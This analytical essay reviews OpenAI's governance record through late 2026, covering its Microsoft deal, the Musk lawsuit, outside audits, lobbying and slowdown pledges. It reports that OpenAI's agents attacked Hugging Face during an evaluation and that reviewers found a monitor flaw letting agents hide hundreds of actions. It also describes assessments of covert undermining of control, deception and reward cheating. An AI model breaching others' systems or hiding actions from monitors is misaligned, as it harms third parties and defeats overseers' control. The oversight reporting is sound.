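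OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Neither company was neutral, because a declaration could free OpenAI from some of its obligations and take away Microsoft's rights.

The independent panel that the companies agreed on in October 2025 could have settled such a dispute. But the same agreement, published by OpenAI (2025), extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". A finding by the panel that OpenAI had reached AGI would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights, but would no longer have denied Microsoft access to AGI.

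In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that removed most of what remained. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments are no longer tied to AGI, so neither company has that financial reason to declare AGI too early or too late. The change also leaves OpenAI with no known outside body to judge whether AGI has arrived, although its Charter promises still depend on how close AGI is.

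### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a commercial business. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported that he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Other reports put the maximum sum at $134 billion.

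On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full change only in 2023, while OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. OpenAI also presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that it probably needed a for-profit arm with major investors, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, though SFist reported that an antitrust question remained unresolved.

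The jury answered only questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) explained, and Musk announced an appeal. The verdict removed an immediate threat to the restructuring but didn't settle whether OpenAI had honoured its charitable purpose. Musk's motives were also open to question because he owned a competing AI company. The attorneys general have a stronger claim to speak for the public than he does, and they can still act if OpenAI breaks the 2025 agreements.

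### Towards a stock-market listing

Ordinary shares also made it easier for OpenAI to go public. On 8 June 2026 the company announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration document for an American share listing, but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By October, Altman had ruled out a listing that year as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

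OpenAI's finances support its argument about capital. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* cites reports that the company expects about $36 billion in revenue in 2026 but that from 2026 to 2030 it will spend nearly $280 billion more cash than it takes in. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Few donors could provide that much, and investors would probably demand a great deal in return for accepting a tight cap. This explains why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares, but it doesn't explain why the nonprofit needed less authority over matters other than safety.

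A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors. That right comes with a special class of shares, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up. But issuing new shares dilutes the Foundation's ordinary stake. If all the money raised in March bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake would have fallen from 26% to about 22%. Holders of about 86% of the other shares could then remove a director, down from 90%. On the other hand, a public prospectus would probably reveal more about the warrant and the safety committee than OpenAI has disclosed so far.

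### The four claims today

OpenAI's claim about the basic-income experiment is largely accurate, since the company funded most of the payments in the guaranteed-income trial. The description "world's most comprehensive" is harder to defend because the trial did not test a universal payment.

The restructuring removed the cap on returns that OpenAI's plans had described, so shareholders can now gain without limit. The rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety questions is a partial substitute. It applies at any level of profit, while the cap affected investors' incentives only when very large returns were possible. But the rule depends on directors to recognise a safety question and resist pressure from shareholders, whereas the cap would have reduced the financial reward for taking safety risks.

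The nonprofit Foundation has kept part of its power to override commercial interests. It can stop a dangerous release and replace the company's directors, but it no longer has the authority to put the mission ahead of profit in every decision.

OpenAI dropped the claim that it could cancel obligations to shareholders for the sake of safety. Neither its description of the new structure nor the published agreement with California includes such a power. If the safety committee halts a release, shareholders may lose money, but they keep their shares and their claim on all future earnings.

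## Did outside audits, government access and public input follow?

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the nonprofit can't give the public an outsider's view of OpenAI. In February and May 2023, OpenAI discussed four checks that could provide one: independent audits before a release, independent review before training, government insight into large training runs, and decisions by the public about how AI may behave.

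### From audits to tests

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". This was a hope, since it expressed an opinion and set no date. But "efforts like ours" includes OpenAI, so readers could reasonably expect the company to seek audits. OpenAI also intended to say more about audits later in 2023.

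OpenAI gave more detail about audits in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that qualified third parties would audit its risk evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. This was firmer than its February statement, though OpenAI would decide how often the audits took place. The April 2025 version replaced the audits with outside evaluations, which OpenAI would arrange if it thought a release warranted them and evaluators were available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, says only that the company "may" seek input from outside experts.

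A tester measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, while an auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against a standard and chooses which evidence to examine. If OpenAI reported that a model's safeguards were adequate, a tester could try to defeat them. An auditor would also ask who approved the rating, whether anyone had overruled a bad result, and whether the company released the same version it had tested.

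Before 2026, OpenAI mostly arranged for outside groups to test its models. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources. The Center could not train the model further or test the final version. METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, evaluated GPT-4o after its text version was public, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*, so their findings could not have influenced that launch.

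Outside testers' access then improved. OpenAI wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given them early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and laboratory planning. But METR disclosed that its GPT-5 report needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publication.

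In August 2024 OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. The US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested o1 before its full release that December. They could report problems to OpenAI but had no power to stop a launch.

### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test models before release. They did not specify how long the tests should last or what a model had to pass. A table in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives OpenAI 100% for both red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and letting outsiders report problems. The average across 16 companies and all the commitments was 53%. The table is a second-hand summary of scores based on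 public evidence, but it supports the view that OpenAI did better than most. It does not show that audits took place, because a company could earn full marks without admitting an auditor.

OpenAI and 15 other companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The commitments covered safety frameworks and the thresholds at which risks become intolerable. The companies also agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public took part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by explaining that none of them had.

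### "Employee-like access"

Outside researchers got much closer access to OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

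METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The reviewers found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could cut sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose the cuts.

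This exercise is good evidence for giving testers inside access, since a tester who could only send prompts to a finished model would probably have missed the flaw. It also shows how much control OpenAI kept over what the public learned.

On 12 September, after Anthropic announced a similar plan, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, the company published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such delays so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. But a long delay could let a company release an AI model before the public heard about its faults.

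OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord, between President Trump and six technology companies, covers an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. An auditor with access to the whole company could come closer to fulfilling the February 2023 promise than any tester has. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

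On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the agreements to its promise of independent assessment under the accord. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

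| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second assessment will cover monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
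| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

These terms give assessors less access than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This restriction matters because employees can tell an assessor what it has failed to look for.

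OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Companies also worry that assessors could take trade secrets to rivals. That is a good reason to require secure computers and confidentiality rules, but a weaker reason for a company to decide whom an assessor may interview.

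The publication terms are better than those from the summer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

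Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. He also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down OpenAI's interest in buying it for more than $5 billion. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers is closer to consulting than to auditing. Under the reported terms, none of the four can stop a release.

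### What outsiders could learn

OpenAI usually publishes its test results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The card for GPT-4o appeared in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI had an argument for the omission, because the White House commitments required reports only for significant new models, but the company decided for itself which models were significant.

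In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

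Altman wrote that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI such powers. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. This was a real correction, but it came only after a journalist exposed the practice. Because the agreements discouraged criticism, the scarcity of public complaints from former staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that the company's safety testing was sound.

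### Review before training

OpenAI's second idea in February 2023 was that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems. At that stage, reviewers could examine how capable OpenAI expected the model to become, how securely the company would contain it, what the monitors would look for and what result would end the training run. They could not test the model itself because it would not exist yet.

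There is no public record of an outside review before a training run began. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI wrote that risk assessment may take place during development, but it described outside experts as assessing risks, safeguards and proposed deployments, not as approving a run in advance. Lehane wrote that OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra before wider use inside the company. That check came after training had begun, and he did not mention any outside reviewer. METR's new assessment draws on saved versions of the model and records from a training run, so it also depends on training that has already happened.

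Evaluators can check a model before its developer prepares to release it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers provided their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release anything. However, it can't reveal a danger before the developer has created the model.

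The case for a review before training is stronger now than in 2023, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an audit just before public release would have come too late to prevent that.

### Government insight into training

OpenAI also thought it important that "major world governments have insight about training runs above a certain scale". This was mainly a recommendation to governments, and the United States acted on it first. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

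The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. OpenAI's agreement to let the American institute test its models continued, but it is voluntary and gives officials no general right to know which models are in training.

The European Union now has the strongest rules of this kind. Its threshold is ten times lower, so the same cluster would reach it in about three days. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will, so officials may hear about a large run before it ends. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards.

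Under the same framework, OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, but does not regard an update as necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. It tells the authorities about serious incidents when the law requires it. The framework's definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

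The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses only internally, where the risk is that they evade human oversight. A government may therefore learn much less about an experimental system that never leaves the company than about a commercial product. California's transparency law narrows this gap by requiring large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state.

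A few governments have partial insight into American training runs, though some of what OpenAI shares with them is compulsory. Officials in most other countries have no comparable arrangement.

### Who sets the bounds of AI behaviour?

In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wrote that people around the world "should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems". It admitted it did not know how to design such a process, but planned to experiment.

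The experiments began quickly. Three days later, OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for democratic ways to decide what rules AI should follow within the law, as it announced in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the winners tried a range of methods:

- The Democratic Fine-Tuning team built a chatbot that presented people with scenarios and turned their answers into "value cards" for them to review.
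- Inclusive.AI gave participants voting tokens to spread across many statements, so that they could show how strongly they felt.
- Collective Dialogues looked for rules that opposing groups could accept. Every guideline it produced with Americans, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

The last result is encouraging because it shows people can agree on rules for AI even when they disagree politically. The teams also found problems that a larger programme would face. Opinions could change from one day to the next, and people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. In the Philippines, the news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in local languages. Each Collective Dialogues session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI from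 answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them.

In January 2024, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. A year later, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described pilot studies with about 1,000 people but still referred to broader public input as future work.

OpenAI's fullest attempt to gather public input came in August 2025. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive questions. An AI system ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

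That 80% is weaker support for the rules than it appears. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained the ranking system partly on data about human preferences, so the system might agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI also chose the questions, participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI says it adopted some of the study's proposals for the next version of the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. This is the clearest case of public input changing the written rules. But staff and AI systems drafted the proposals from participants' rankings, and OpenAI did not ask participants whether the drafts reflected their views. It was also less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules, which users can't override.

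OpenAI had sensible reasons for rejecting some proposals. For example, a person judging a single political message can't see the danger of someone generating a million of them. But the public only advised, and OpenAI kept the final say over every rule. In 2026 OpenAI still described collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

### The record by promise

| Promise | Strength | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
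|---|---|---|---|
| Submit to independent audits before release | Hope | Outsiders tested many models, some only after launch; full audits did not become routine | Partly kept |
| Say more about audits during 2023 | Intention, with a deadline | OpenAI described them in December 2023, then weakened the plan in 2025 | Kept |
| Get independent review before training | Hope, "at some point" | No public instance | Not yet testable |
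| Give major governments insight into large training runs | Hope, addressed mainly to governments | The US requirement ended in 2025; EU and Californian rules give partial insight | Partly kept |
| Experiment with public input | Intention | Ten grants, pilot studies and a survey that changed some rules | Kept |
| Let people democratically decide AI's bounds and defaults | Hope | OpenAI consults the public but makes the decisions | Not yet testable |
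| Give evaluators employee-like access (September 2026) | Commitment | Four pilots with restricted access | Partly kept |

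## Has OpenAI supported the binding rules it called for?

Assessors invited by a company can see only what it chooses to show them, unless a law requires more. Altman asked for such a law when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a licensing body for large AI models, safety standards and compulsory independent audits, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for AI to be regulated*. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that the new agency could be American or global. It would license systems above a capability threshold and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke the standards.

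These were recommendations to Congress, so OpenAI broke no promise when Congress didn't act on them. But its conduct on later bills is evidence of how much it wanted such rules.

### Europe and California, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI had already asked for lighter rules in Europe, where the EU was drafting its AI Act. The Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Time* magazine obtained documents from the European Commission and reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In a September 2022 paper, the company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

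This lobbying is compatible with Altman's testimony. He wanted licences for models above a threshold, and OpenAI thought that existing models fell below it.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test because it applied only to very large models. Developers that spent more than $100 million training a model would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill included two of Altman's three proposals, but not the licence. In August 2024, Kwon wrote to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it is important to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

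Wiener replied that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill, since it covered anyone doing business in the state. He also noted that OpenAI had not criticised any specific provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. OpenAI had supported a federal bill to give the AI Safety Institute permanent legal status, but that bill would have imposed no safety duties on developers, and Congress did not pass it.

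### Relief from state laws

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield AI companies from state rules. It counted 781 state AI bills introduced that year and argued that complying with burdensome state laws would help China catch up. In return for this relief, companies would share their knowledge and models with the government under a voluntary partnership. Federal law often overrides, or preempts, state law, but The Verge Today pointed out that there were effectively no federal AI laws to replace the state ones.

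Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, before the Commerce Committee. He said it would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI if companies needed government approval to release powerful models. He still wanted light federal regulation, and said companies would struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules. His opposition to required approval reversed the most important part of his 2023 proposal, an agency that would grant and revoke licences for models.

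The industry wanted relief from state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

California was by then considering SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. In a letter that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating federal and European requirements. It suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Harmonising the rules would have reduced companies' paperwork. But an agreement with CAISI is voluntary, so a company could have met a legal duty through an agreement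 it had helped to negotiate.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires safety plans and incident reports, became law in December 2025. OpenAI expressed support for it while again asking for a federal law. In September 2026, Lehane listed both among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That accurately describes OpenAI's later position on SB 53, but leaves out the exemption OpenAI sought while legislators were still working on the bill.

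### Brockman's donation

Leading the Future is a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". OpenAI president Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million, and it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The group's first target, chosen in late 2025, was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

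OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. No public evidence contradicts this, so the donation shouldn't count as company spending. It is still relevant because Brockman is OpenAI's president and signed the voluntary White House accord on the company's behalf. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation". The *New York Times* reported in September 2026 that the couple had later backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

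OpenAI also lobbies directly. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. OpenAI's share is unclear from this total. The article also describes OpenAI's support for a state bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophes.

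### The Blueprint of June 2026

In April 2026, critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Two months later, OpenAI published a much more detailed proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), usually called the Blueprint.

OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws first and Congress then builds a national law on what those laws have in common. Developers would have to test for severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, secure unreleased model weights and report critical incidents involving deployed models. Large developers would also need an annual independent audit. OpenAI wrote that liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", which seems to conflict with its support for the state liability bill.

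Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. But CAISI could not "approve or block deployments". If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

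Under that last rule, CAISI's budget affects how many models are fully evaluated before release. Suppose the deadline is 60 days and CAISI can evaluate two models in that time. If five developers each submit a model at once, three could reach the public without a finished evaluation. OpenAI asked Congress to fund CAISI better, but a later Congress could weaken the requirement just by cutting the agency's budget.

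OpenAI wrote in its policy agenda the next day that federal law should override state laws on frontier risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". This is a significant change from March 2025, when it wanted relief from state bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation. CAISI might need years to prepare for compulsory evaluations, and OpenAI did not say whether state laws would stay in force until then.

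When Altman visited Washington that week, he planned to argue against requiring government approval for new models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes Dean W. Ball, a former White House adviser, who supported leaving the tests to CAISI because a civilian agency working mostly in the open would be less likely to turn them into a licensing system. A government that can refuse a licence might delay useful models or punish a company it dislikes. But it may use such power without a licensing law. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

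Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported that October, is a useful comparison because the two companies have similar commercial interests.

| | Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI's Blueprint, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes, by refusing or revoking a licence | No | Yes, if a judge agrees that the model poses an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
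| Outside checks | Independent audits | Annual audits, periodic technical assessments and a CAISI evaluation | Periodic evaluations by registered evaluators, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| State laws | Not part of the proposal | Federal law overrides those on frontier safety | Federal law overrides some |

Anthropic's bill would allow the government to act only in extreme cases. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House.

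### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's position changed again after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 29 July, Altman said he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) described this as a change of approach.

In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53. A year earlier, it had wanted to satisfy the law's requirements by other means. OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry", though an expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) saw commercial motives as well. Lehane later said the company had advocated in California for a rule requiring developers to notify another organisation promptly in writing if a model under development or evaluation broke through that organisation's security and reached protected systems or data.

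That request closes a gap in OpenAI's own Blueprint. The Blueprint would have required reports only of incidents involving deployed models, so it might not have covered an attack during an evaluation, like the one on Hugging Face.

Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September out of concern that AI could accelerate its own development. Lehane wrote that this prospect "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI had offered such commitments 18 months earlier. He wanted developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. The rules would cover only the few laboratories building the most capable systems.

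He also endorsed four California bills. SB 813 would set up a process for choosing qualified assessors of AI risk, AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors, SB 1119 would protect young users of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 would require gene-synthesis screening. Lehane attributed the change of position on some of them to growing AI capabilities. He would have preferred federal standards for assessors but backed SB 813 because Congress had not acted.

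OpenAI endorsed the four bills after they had passed the legislature, too late to help them win votes. Newsom had signed two of them the day before the endorsements, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI's support may have encouraged him to sign the other two.

### Bills in Congress

OpenAI had a chance to support a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, while its outcome was still undecided. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the original version would stop states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

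On 15 September, Lehane backed parts of the bill, including compulsory independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Altman had asked for such a requirement more than three years earlier. The company also endorsed three bills on AI and biological weapons, as NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026) reported.

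OpenAI privately told lawmakers in November that it supported tighter controls on China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them, according to a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources and cited by Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*. OpenAI argues publicly that a lead in chips gives American developers more freedom to pace their work. Its support is poor evidence that it will accept limits on itself, because the controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

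The FRONTIER Act became less attractive to the industry. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she was also adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version conflicts with OpenAI's Blueprint, which called for a single national framework.

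La Notizia's *Superintelligenza, OpenAI chiede limiti alle capacità dell'IA* pointed out that Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence on 30 November without proposing a law to enforce them, hours after Amodei had asked Congress for binding rules. OpenAI had not withdrawn its September request for legislation, so the omission doesn't prove that it had changed its mind again.

Congress still had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Democrats had won both chambers in November, but the White House remained Republican. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expected this division to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

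### Principle, profit or a change of mind?

OpenAI can fairly claim that it has long preferred national rules that cover only frontier AI. It opposed SB 1047 for that reason, and in 2026 it supported state laws partly as templates for Congress. But this preference explains which government OpenAI wanted to make the rules, not how strict it wanted them to be. If it had simply wanted federal regulation of frontier AI, it could have proposed a binding law in March 2025. Instead, it proposed a voluntary partnership, and two months later Altman rejected federal approval of models.

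Commercial interest explains that period better. It also fits the Blueprint, where OpenAI accepted duties to test, report and publish but still no official power to stop a launch. Compulsory evaluations would add fairly little burden for a company that already works with CAISI. The more specific suspicion that OpenAI wants regulation to burden small competitors is weaker, because the FRONTIER Act would exempt developers below its compute threshold and most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Commercial interest doesn't always lead to the same position either, since Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares when it proposed letting a court block a model.

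The strongest evidence that OpenAI really changed its mind is its request for a duty to notify the victims of its models. The request responds to a particular failure, and the duty would force OpenAI to disclose incidents it might prefer to keep private. The attack can't explain the whole change, because the Blueprint had proposed compulsory evaluations and audits a month earlier. Growing capabilities, the reason Lehane gave, could explain both steps, as could public pressure. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

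The way to tell these explanations apart is to see whether OpenAI supports a rule that works against its interests at a time when its support could matter. OpenAI has backed federal audits when its support could matter, and the revised FRONTIER Act will show whether it also backs a rule that works against its interests. If OpenAI campaigns for the bill even though stricter state laws would survive, commercial interest will be a less convincing explanation. If it withdraws its support, it probably agreed to audits in exchange for relief from state laws. Supporting Altman's original proposal would be stronger evidence, because a licensing agency could keep a finished model off the market, and OpenAI's own plan for a federal law still excludes that power.

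## When does OpenAI say it will slow down or stop, and has it?

Because the United States has no agency that licenses AI models, OpenAI largely decides for itself when to slow down or stop. It has written about slowing down or stopping since 2023, and it paused parts of its work several times between July and October 2026. The latest pause ended on 1 October. In November, OpenAI asked other labs to agree on limits that would bind all of them.

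### The ideas of 2023

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI suggested that projects close to AGI might coordinate a slowdown at critical junctures, partly to give society time to adapt. It also suggested that the most advanced labs might agree to limit the growth of the compute they use to create new models. OpenAI thought it important to have public standards for when a lab should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one from use. In May 2023, it also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by an international agency.

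These were hopes, and each needed the agreement of other developers or governments. No such agreement followed. OpenAI also did not say how fast compute or capability should grow, or which junctures were critical. Its total computing capacity grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025.

A limit on compute would also have been looser than it sounds. Suppose the leading labs had agreed to no more than double their training compute each year. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as about 2.8 times the compute. Combined with the doubling, that would have allowed growth equivalent to about 5.7 times the compute each year. A limit on capability would count the gains from better algorithms, but labs would first have to agree on how to measure capability, and OpenAI had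 no measure to offer in 2023.

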